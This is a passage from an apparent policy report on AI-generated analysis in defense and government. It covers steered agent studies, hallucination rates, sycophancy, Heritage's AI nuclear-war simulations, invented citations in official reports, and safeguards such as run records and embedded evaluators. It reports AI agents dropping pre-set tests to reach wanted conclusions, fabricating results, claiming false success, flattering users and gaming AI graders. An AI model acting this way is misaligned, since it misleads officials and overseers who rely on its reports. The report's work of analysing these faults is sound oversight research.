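|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Runs that conclude in its favor | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code mostly reached the wanted conclusion by leaving out its own rules for judging the results. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a test it had set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six results to be significant. Under the new instruction, only two of 20 did. In one run, the test it had planned did not give a significant result, and it substituted an easier one. Anyone who read the estimates could see that the support was weak, but an official who read only the conclusion would have been told that the hypothesis was right.

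In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some agents also wrote confident reports on results they had made up entirely.

A smaller version of the same problem is a model that guesses a fact it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed wrong instead of declining to answer. The firm's figures from October and November 2026 vary enormously:

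| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so the share of its answers that are wrong can be much lower. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. At a rate of 59 percent, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so roughly 28 percent of the answers it gives are false. At a rate of 4 percent, fewer than 3 percent are false.

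A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis results, at 1 percent. The test measures recall, so an agent that can look facts up should do better. But if a model guesses a missile's range in a memo, the next study may copy the guess as data, as happened with the Army's rates of advance.

### When the model leans toward its user unasked

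A program manager who gets an unwelcome answer may reply "are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines flaws in a test of sycophancy, cites an earlier experiment in which that question alone led ten models to change an average of 46 percent of their answers across seven tasks. Some of those changes may have been improvements. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer under pressure, separately from cases in which it drops a wrong one, as a good analyst should when a colleague objects.

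AI advice can flatter people's decisions as well as their beliefs. According to the review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), AI systems that give personal advice approve of users' actions more often than other people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links such flattery to greater reliance on AI, which may in turn expose users to more of it.

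Anthropic's own measurements are more encouraging. The company reports, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude was sycophantic in only 9 percent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. It measured this with an automatic classifier whose criteria included whether Claude pushed back and held its position when challenged. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. These higher rates are a little worrying for squishy problems, because neither subject has answers that a model can easily check, though advice about relationships is very different from force planning.

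These percentages cannot be compared because they measure different things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" for anything from accepting a false claim to praising the user too much. A model that rarely flatters might still abandon a correct estimate when a general objects.

Developers can probably reduce sycophancy, because at least part of it comes from training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research that found models changed their answers because their training rewarded agreeing over being correct. The newer models' resistance to assigned beliefs may be progress, but nobody has shown what caused it. GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned politics but reported false effects in nearly every simulated trial, so resistance to one kind of steering is weak evidence of resistance to others.

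Users can help reduce sycophancy by wording their requests differently. Britain's AI Security Institute tested this by presenting the same content to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a question, a plain statement, a belief and a firm conviction. An official might, for instance, ask whether a bomber is worth its cost instead of announcing that it is. This takes no extra effort, but it only helps people who want an honest answer.

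### Using many runs to show the range

The low price of a run also helps critics. Miao and colleagues had agents with opposing and neutral views analyze the immigration data, and kept every analysis that passed review instead of only the ones the agents chose to report. They collected 4,392 analyses for about $100. About 71 percent gave a negative estimate, with results ranging from strongly negative to significantly positive. Anyone who saw them all would know that one significant result in either direction proved little.

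They also proposed the m-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is. It is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction, so a result that 2 percent of the analyses match or exceed has an m-value of 0.04. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5 percent had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from the set.

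The m-value depends on which agents are in the comparison set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with more extreme views makes an extreme result look ordinary. A sponsor who controlled the set could therefore rig the comparison too.

The researchers' own method reruns the original agent, with the same prompt, on random parts of the data. If the agent mostly picks an analysis when its result looks good, the method reduces the claimed significance accordingly. In the simulated trial, this cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98 percent to about 5 percent, but it required 640 reruns for each result. The method also misses some real effects. When the researchers added a true 6-point rise in employment, a smaller version with 240 reruns detected an effect in about half of the datasets, compared with 79 percent for a test chosen in advance.

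The correction also assumes that the user wrote the prompt before seeing any results, so it would not catch a sponsor who kept rewording the question until the answer suited them. It also needs a sample of real data to split, and there is none for a force-exchange model of a war that has never happened. Agents could still map the range of such a model's results, but somebody would have to decide which assumptions were reasonable enough to include.

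## Where has AI-generated analysis already been used to support policy?

AI-generated analysis has already appeared in think-tank papers on nuclear strategy, Pentagon reports to Congress, and official reports on health and welfare. Critics of such work may be claiming that somebody used AI, that the analysis was faulty, or that somebody laundered a conclusion through it, and each claim needs different evidence. A disclosure can show that somebody used AI, and a wrong number or an invented source shows that the analysis was faulty. To show laundering, a critic needs evidence that the conclusion came first and that the study disguised this.

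Nobody has shown laundering in any of these five cases, although the first comes close.

| Case | Did somebody use AI? | Was the analysis faulty? | Did somebody launder a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage's nuclear simulations, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in places | Not shown, but the recommendation came first |
| Heritage's TIDALWAVE study, 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pentagon reports to Congress, 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
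| US children's health report, 2025 | Almost certainly | Yes | Not shown |
| Deloitte's report for Australia, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not shown, and unlikely |

### Heritage's simulated nuclear wars

In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization in Washington, published simulations of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay and Peters (2026) concluded in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* that the United States needs more non-strategic nuclear weapons. These generally have less power and a shorter range than strategic weapons, so a country could use them within a region.

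The simulations followed an October 2025 tabletop exercise, which Keay and Peters (2026) describe in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*. Fifteen players, divided into an American and a Chinese team, began the game three weeks into a Chinese invasion. The Chinese team was winning with conventional weapons and did not use nuclear weapons first. The American team used them in the fourth and last turn, when it was nearly out of precision munitions and jet fuel. The Chinese players said they would have fought on.

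Keay and Peters list the American munitions shortage among the exercise's insights. But in the scenario, the United States began with less than 40 percent of the munitions and fuel it needed in some categories, so the shortage was partly an assumption.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, controlled both sides in the simulations. Its system prompt, the instructions used for every run, specified the model's identity, its task and a framework for analyzing the war. The prompt also included a technical appendix, data from the exercise and other military and political analysis.

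The framework centers on "optimal instability", which means enough risk of escalation to make an enemy hesitate, but not enough to set off an all-out nuclear war. In "catastrophic stability", by contrast, a country is so afraid of escalation that it accepts defeat in the conventional war. Keay and Peters take the idea of optimal instability partly from a 1989 RAND study by David Thaler and Glenn Kent, the general who had compared ways of limiting nuclear damage for McNamara.

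Keay and Peters ran 10 batches of 10 runs for each of four "worlds". They randomized how well alliances held together, each side's appetite for risk, regime stability, the conventional balance, supplies and targeting policy. A dash in the table marks a figure they show only in a chart.

| World | US wins | China wins | Negotiated end | Stalemate | All-out nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
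| Baseline | 21% | 32% | 24% | 21% | 2% |
| A: more American non-strategic weapons | 35% | 19% | 31% | – | – |
| B: early American nuclear strike | About 25% | – | – | – | 13.7% |
| C: Chinese nuclear strike on Guam | – | – | 37% | 22% | – |

The paper has two small errors that don't affect its main argument. It describes the United States as "roughly 50 percent less likely" to win than China in the baseline, but 21 percent is about a third less than 32 percent. It also reports a share of 13.7 percent, which is impossible with 100 runs. Thirteen out of 95 would give that share, so perhaps some runs failed.

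The main evidence for buying more weapons comes from World A, where the additional weapons raised the share of American wins by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the runs were independent. Keay and Peters also write that the additional weapons deterred China from using nuclear weapons. But the share of runs in which China used them first fell only from 15 percent to about 10 percent, well within the margin of error of about nine points.

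More runs would narrow these margins, but they would still only measure what GPT-5.1 writes in response to this prompt. A different setup can produce very different behavior. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of another study's simulated conflicts. In Heritage's baseline, one side or the other used nuclear weapons first in only about 20 percent of runs. The models and scenarios differed, so the results do not conflict, but neither is a good estimate of what real governments would do.

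### What the results support

Keay and Peters recommend stealth aircraft with nuclear bombs and cruise missiles, as well as nuclear-capable intermediate-range and hypersonic missiles. They also want more conventional weapons, better missile defenses and hardened bases. They suggest that using nuclear weapons first "may represent the only viable option" to offset weak conventional forces. They call Chinese troops on Taiwan's beaches perhaps the most attractive target.

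Keay and Peters's own results are weak support for that strike. In World B, which included the strike, the United States won only slightly more often than in the baseline, while the share of all-out nuclear exchanges rose from 2 percent to 13.7 percent. The United States won more often in World A, which did not require it to strike first. To their credit, Keay and Peters reported World B, which someone looking only for favorable runs would probably have left out.

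The choice of measure matters here too. Keay and Peters mostly compare the worlds by how often the United States wins. Under their framework, the American position in the baseline is "catastrophic", even though the baseline's 2 percent rate of all-out nuclear war is hard to improve on.

The American players used nuclear weapons because they ran out of conventional munitions, yet none of the four worlds gave the United States more of those munitions instead of more nuclear weapons. The conventional balance varied from run to run, so Keay and Peters could have checked how much it mattered, but they do not report that comparison.

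An outsider could not rerun the study from the paper alone, because it omits the system prompt, the appendix and the ranges of the randomized assumptions. With the prompt, a critic could remove the theory of optimal instability and see whether World A still came out ahead. The paper does name the model, describe the batches and link to a results file for each world, which is more than many Cold War studies offered.

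### Did Heritage's recommendation come first?

The recommendation predated the simulations. In March 2025, Peters and Glickman called for low-yield nuclear missiles on aircraft, ships and ground launchers, along with nuclear-armed hypersonic and ballistic missiles (*Forward Deployment of Non-Strategic Nuclear Weapons Is Needed to Deter Adversary Aggression*). That August, Keay and Peters argued that a limited nuclear war could be fought and won, and proposed the exercise and the AI simulations (*Learning to Love the Bomb?*). In October, Peters proposed 1,125 deployed non-strategic weapons, when the United States had fewer than 200 (*The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal of 2050*).

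The simulation paper cites none of these earlier papers, so a reader could easily think the recommendation came out of the simulations. The earlier papers show that the recommendation came first, but they don't establish a motive. Researchers normally have a hypothesis before they test it, and Peters had published these views openly.

Other tests are less conclusive. The main argument for the weapons has changed while the weapons stayed broadly similar, but the three arguments could all be true at once. In March 2025, the argument was that the weapons could send a nuclear warning to one adversary without alarming the others. In January 2026, it was about winning a war over Taiwan. By August 2026, *The Nuclear Force of Necessity* (Peters and Glickman, 2026) was arguing that the weapons would cover a dangerous gap before new conventional forces arrive.

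That August paper is also evidence against laundering. It cites wargames with human players, but none of its 29 endnotes cites the AI simulations. If the simulations had been meant mainly to sell the weapons, the paper would have been an obvious place to cite them.

Selective reporting is harder to rule out. The project's design included pilot simulations before the exercise, but neither January paper gives the number of pilots or reports their results separately.

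The simulation paper also leaves out contrary evidence. For *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a wargame 15 times and found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to defeat. They also found that American nuclear forces beyond those already planned would have little effect on China's willingness to use its own, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Keay and Peters cite this wargame in their account of the exercise, but not in the simulation paper, whose result conflicts with it.

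There is a case for calling this laundering, because a documented preference came first, the prompt contained a theory in which some risk of nuclear escalation is useful, and the paper then presents that theory's categories as something the simulations "demonstrate". But there is no evidence that the prompt produced World A's advantage. Keay and Peters also disclosed that they had built the theory into the model's instructions, so a careful reader would know not to treat the result as independent.

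### Heritage's fuel and munitions study

TIDALWAVE, the Heritage study of conventional war that the exercise built on, used AI in a way that is easier to check. Creirie and Gustafson (2026) explain in *Chapter 2* that AI agents collected figures, such as how much fuel each type of aircraft burns per hour, from about 14,000 pages of technical documents. A spreadsheet then calculated each side's fuel and munitions for every day of a year-long conflict. Retired officers and other specialists reviewed the work, and every factual claim was supposed to be traceable to at least one of more than 7,000 sources.

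The model still relied on some judgment, because the specialists adjusted values such as flights per day to fit doctrine, history and what seemed reasonable. The team also suspected from the start that fuel and munitions were among the biggest American weaknesses. That suspicion gave them a reason to study the question, but it is weak evidence that they had decided the answer beforehand.

The study warned that the United States could reach a breaking point within weeks. Heritage's researchers briefed officials and members of Congress on the project, according to The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded. The authors told Fox News that the Trump administration had asked for redactions even though all their data were public. The redactions may have been prudent, but they make the study harder for outsiders to check.

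### AI analysis inside the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is using language models much more widely. Its January 2026 strategy set out seven priority AI projects (Department of War, 2026). One, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", that is, from designing a campaign to striking a target. Another, Ender's Foundry, uses AI to speed up the development of simulations.

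Staff can also use commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Staff can use ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Oliverio (2026) in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. By late September, the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

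The Pentagon's use of AI most relevant to budgets is in writing reports to Congress, which help members judge how the department spends its money. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quoted the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". The Greek news site hashmag.gr reported that it was unclear what process the Pentagon had for checking the reports' accuracy, though this does not mean they were wrong.

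One Army War College class had a language model recommend the outcome of a wargame without giving it criteria. The model chose its own: risk against decisiveness, how well each plan combined different kinds of forces, and how it involved allies. According to War Room, the college's online journal, these broadly matched the curriculum. The instructors suggested setting the criteria themselves in future. Leaving that choice to the model is harmless in a classroom, but in a force-planning study it would mean letting the model choose the measure of effectiveness.

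In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes that planners use AI models to estimate how China would respond to an American attack. In one invented example, the model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases and a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam. Peters would keep humans in charge and treat the model as one input among several. But nobody could check figures like these against past nuclear exchanges, because there have been none.

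In 2022 the Defense Department made one office responsible for overseeing the responsible use of AI. GAO found that the office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

### Official reports with invented sources

The clearest faults have turned up outside defense, where anyone can look up a citation. In May 2025 a presidential commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The report credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper on anxiety in teenagers that she said she had not written. Other researchers said the report had misdescribed real studies.

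The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. This is strong evidence that somebody used AI for at least part of the references. The White House did not confirm this and blamed "formatting issues". The commission replaced the report with a corrected version.

The February 2025 order that created the commission told it to assess the threat from the overuse of medicines and from certain foods and chemicals. Officials had therefore named the causes they suspected before the review began, but the order did not prescribe a conclusion. Drafts would be better evidence. They could show that somebody wrote a claim first and then had a model supply a study to support it, which would be laundering, or that the model produced both together, which would more likely be carelessness.

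Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge alerted the press, and in October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of its fee.

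There is little reason to suspect that Deloitte was passing off its client's view as independent analysis, because the review criticized the client's own system, including its "punitive assumptions" about unemployed people. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The remaining evidence may well have been enough to support them, but if so, the invented sources only made the review look better supported than it was.

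## Do the old safeguards carry over to AI advice?

Christopher Rudge could expose Deloitte's invented book because a book's existence can be checked. A study of how many missiles to buy, steered toward a preferred answer, might cite only real sources and still be wrong because it relied on one convenient assumption or reported only one favorable run out of 20. The methods of the Pentagon's cost estimators and weapons testers, and Britain's rules for official models, suggest four safeguards for AI advice: a record of how the result was produced, a rerun by an office that would prefer a different answer, an official accountable for the assumptions, and a comparison of the result with later events.

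### A record of every run

AI improves the provenance record more than any other safeguard. A provenance record lists the sources, assumptions, prompts and runs behind a result, including the runs that the office left out. Human analysts often kept no such record. GAO, for instance, could find no record of the constants that drove losses in one of the Army's combat models. The software that runs an AI agent can save every instruction, file, command and output automatically, so keeping a full record now takes very little effort.

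The record should include the exact version of the model, its settings and system prompt, every file it could read, the code it wrote and any changes people made afterward. It should include the raw commands as well as the agent's account of them, since Gunsilius and colleagues found an agent describing a result-driven search as a mere check. It should also list how many runs were made and how many produced the finding, because a finding that appeared in 19 of 20 runs is much stronger than one that appeared once, but the reports could look identical.

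Trehan and Chopra (2026) provide a small example of why the number of attempts matters. They tried four times to have a pipeline of six AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author. Anyone who saw only that paper might think the pipeline was reliable. Trehan and Chopra also found that agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures, which is another reason to keep the raw output.

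The record is weak because the sponsor usually keeps it. An office can do exploratory runs on another account and log only the final one. An auditor could make this harder by keeping the logs for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, but would still miss runs on a contractor's computer. The office could also give the auditor its question and its measure of effectiveness before the first run, so the auditor could see any later change.

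Even a full record may not be enough to repeat the work, because AI companies also retire old models. In a few years, nobody may be able to rerun Heritage's simulations on GPT-5.1, even with the full prompt. An office could avoid this by using a model whose files it can store, though perhaps with lower-quality results.

### Reruns by a rival office

Checking a military service's analysis used to require a staff of rival analysts. A congressional aide who had the Air Force's prompt and files could now change one assumption and rerun the study in an afternoon for a few dollars. That would help Congress, which has far fewer analysts than the Pentagon. But an aide who had only the Air Force's files would still lack independent data, as RAND's analysts did during the missile gap.

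A rerun is also much less useful if both offices make the same mistakes. Suppose each office has a 20 percent chance, p, of making a particular error, and comparing their reports reveals it only if one office avoids it. If the correlation between the offices' errors is ρ, the chance that both make it is p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation | Both teams make the error | If one team makes it, chance that the other avoids it |
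|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Adding more runs of the same model does not solve the problem. If the errors in each pair of n runs have correlation ρ, averaging the runs reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 runs are equivalent to about 1.9 independent runs, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

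The correlation for defense questions is unknown, but there are signs that it could be high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time when Gunsilius and colleagues gave it the same data. A model from a different company may not be enough. In Allen and Peterson's hospital test, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all shifted their estimates toward zero when the user wanted to show no effect. The Pentagon has had this problem before, when the Institute for Defense Analyses built a combat model from the Army's ATLAS and missed the same error in air support. A useful rival should therefore have a different model, different documents and different people choosing the assumptions.

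The AI company may also have an interest in the answer. Google, OpenAI and xAI all supply models to the Pentagon, and an official might ask one of them whether the department should buy more AI. Outsiders already have reason to check what these companies claim about their products, and *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one such claim to argue for independent evaluation. A company could influence the answer through training or a hidden instruction, and the office using the model would have trouble noticing. In February 2025 users found that the system prompt for xAI's Grok instructed it to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. The method was crude, and users discovered it because Grok revealed its instructions.

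### An official who answers for the assumptions

AI strengthens the case for Nicholas Macpherson's recommendation that a named senior official answer for each important government model, because a language model that lacks a number may supply one that nobody chose. Unlike a language model, an official can be questioned by a committee about a casualty breakpoint and may damage their career by answering poorly.

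No official could vouch for all 40,000 inputs to a model like IDAGAM. But AI agents can vary the inputs with little effort and find the few that change the conclusion, and the official could then vouch for those in writing. This safeguard would fail if the official signed dozens of AI-written studies a week without reading them.

Experiments on teams of AI agents give some support for putting one party in charge. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because in a group of 100 patients, treating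 27 of the 28 with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each already averages $1,445. The agents therefore had to trade safety against cost, much as force planners do.

The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore a failure or treat it as somebody else's responsibility.

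Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one coder the authority to change any file to meet it.

An AI safety lead is not a human official, and unlike rival military services, the agents were all working toward the program's success. Still, the result suggests a risk for an office that has one agent gather data, another run the model and a third write the report. Each may do its task well while none checks whether the conclusion follows.

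### Comparison with later outcomes

Independent cost estimates have the best record of any safeguard because the final bill eventually shows whose estimate was right. An office can score AI forecasts the same way, and sooner, because it takes little compute to have a model forecast hundreds of small, near-term events, such as next quarter's missile deliveries or the results of a scheduled test.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for scientific research. It gave six models a 2025 snapshot of the literature, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them and compared these with what scientists published in 2026. The models anticipated broad directions fairly well but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures whether a model can anticipate what researchers will do, not whether the research is good. But the scores depend on what was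 later published rather than on how persuasive the proposals sound.

Testing models on old cases would avoid the wait for new outcomes, but the answers are probably in the models' training data. If an office gave a model the evidence from February 1960 and asked how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1961, the model could reproduce the correct answer, four, without inferring it from the evidence.

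AI models also change much faster than weapons programs. Anthropic's Fable 5 was a leading model in August 2026, and Fable 5.2 was out by November. A cost overrun can take ten years to appear, and by then the office's record will be for a model that nobody uses. The office would do better to score its own procedures, and to test each new model on short-term questions before trusting it with longer-term ones. Neither kind of score would help much in judging advice about nuclear war, which can't be checked against an outcome if the war never happens.

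### What a computer can check

Mathematicians have a much stronger safeguard. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program rejects any step that does not. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic's interest in the result did not affect the check. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture, but that takes much less reading than the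 proof.

Lean could check parts of a defense study too. It could prove that two warheads, each with a 57 percent chance of destroying a silo, have a combined chance of about 81 percent if their failures are independent, but not that the failures are independent, that the accuracy estimate is right, or that surviving silos are the right thing to count. The argument over the MX was about those questions, not the multiplication.

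In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected leading agents' papers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

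Models can show good judgment when it soon becomes clear whether a choice was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end would make the model more efficient than the experts.

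Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split within political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If defense is similar, AI will be most useful for analyzing the alternatives after someone has set the question. It will be less reliable at deciding which alternatives to compare and by what measure, and advocates have gotten much of their influence from those choices.

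### Can AI review the analysis?

An office with more AI-written studies than its staff can review will be tempted to have AI review them. This should work for some faults. A model can recalculate percentages, compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the report, and, if it has access to a library, look for invented references. Judging whether a study's question was sensible is harder.

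Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Ten experienced researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. From these scores, Baig and colleagues built 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better, and asked AI models to pick the better one. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human experts. The other models did about as well as guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

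The models were also inconsistent. Reversing the order of two proposals caused changes of up to 25 percentage points in a model's stated probability that one was better. An office can catch this by presenting the proposals in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This is worrying in a reviewer of defense studies, because a sponsor's question may be the main source of bias.

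Human reviewers were not very consistent either. Other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance, before Baig and colleagues added the discussions and selected confident judgments. The 77 percent figure therefore describes experts on the clearest cases. A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. The test still does not support letting a model decide which of two force plans is wiser.

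If an AI reviewer becomes the gatekeeper, the AI writing the studies may learn to write what gets its approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator, reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression. Cold War analysts took a few years to learn to write for McNamara's staff in much the same way.

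### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Independent evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The natural comparison is with the government offices that check the Pentagon.

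| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Who could withdraw the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | They publish, but OpenAI can redact and request delays | OpenAI |
| CAPE | The services' cost data, by law | Limited | Congress |
| Operational test office | Test data, by law | Public annual reports until 2026 | Congress |
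| GAO | Agency records, by law | Routine | Congress |

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first embedded assessment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. METR is arguably more financially independent of Anthropic than CAPE is of the Defense Secretary, who controls CAPE's budget. But METR's access is less secure than CAPE's, because a company can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

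The first assessment, which took over eleven weeks, shows what such access can achieve. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was true but left out some of the uncertainty, as the CIA's published Iraq estimate did in 2002, though to a lesser degree. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the omission without seeing both versions.

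Readers still had to take much of METR's argument on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Pentagon could publish a similar list of the main assumptions in a secret force-planning study, showing which ones it withheld and how much the conclusion depends on those.

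A good evaluation requires more than access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators may also have no say over what a company does with its model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, rated GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards.

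Embedded evaluators also look for different problems than GAO and CAPE do. They can find out whether a model tends to flatter its users or hides its reasoning, but not whether a program office ran it 20 times and kept the most favorable result. The Pentagon would need its own auditors to check for that, and the office overseeing its responsible use of AI was badly short of staff in early 2026.

### Is disclosure enough?

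Existing disclosure rules largely do not cover defense analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. But it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, which would cover most official reports. The act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. In the United States, civilian agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The civilian inventories list each agency's tools and uses, so even they would not reveal that a model wrote a chapter of a particular study.

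A simple label would still do some good. If Deloitte had disclosed its use of an OpenAI model in July 2025, the department might have checked the references before publishing the review. Adding a label takes almost no effort, and requiring one would make hiding AI use a clear breach of the rules.

But readers can learn little from a label about whether a conclusion is sound. Heritage disclosed its use of GPT-5.1, yet readers of the paper could not test what the prompt contributed. As more officials use AI, the label will also appear on nearly everything, including careful work. Readers also skip caveats. The agencies admitted in a footnote to their 1958 estimate that the figure of 500 missiles was arbitrary, but the figure still shaped public debate for years.

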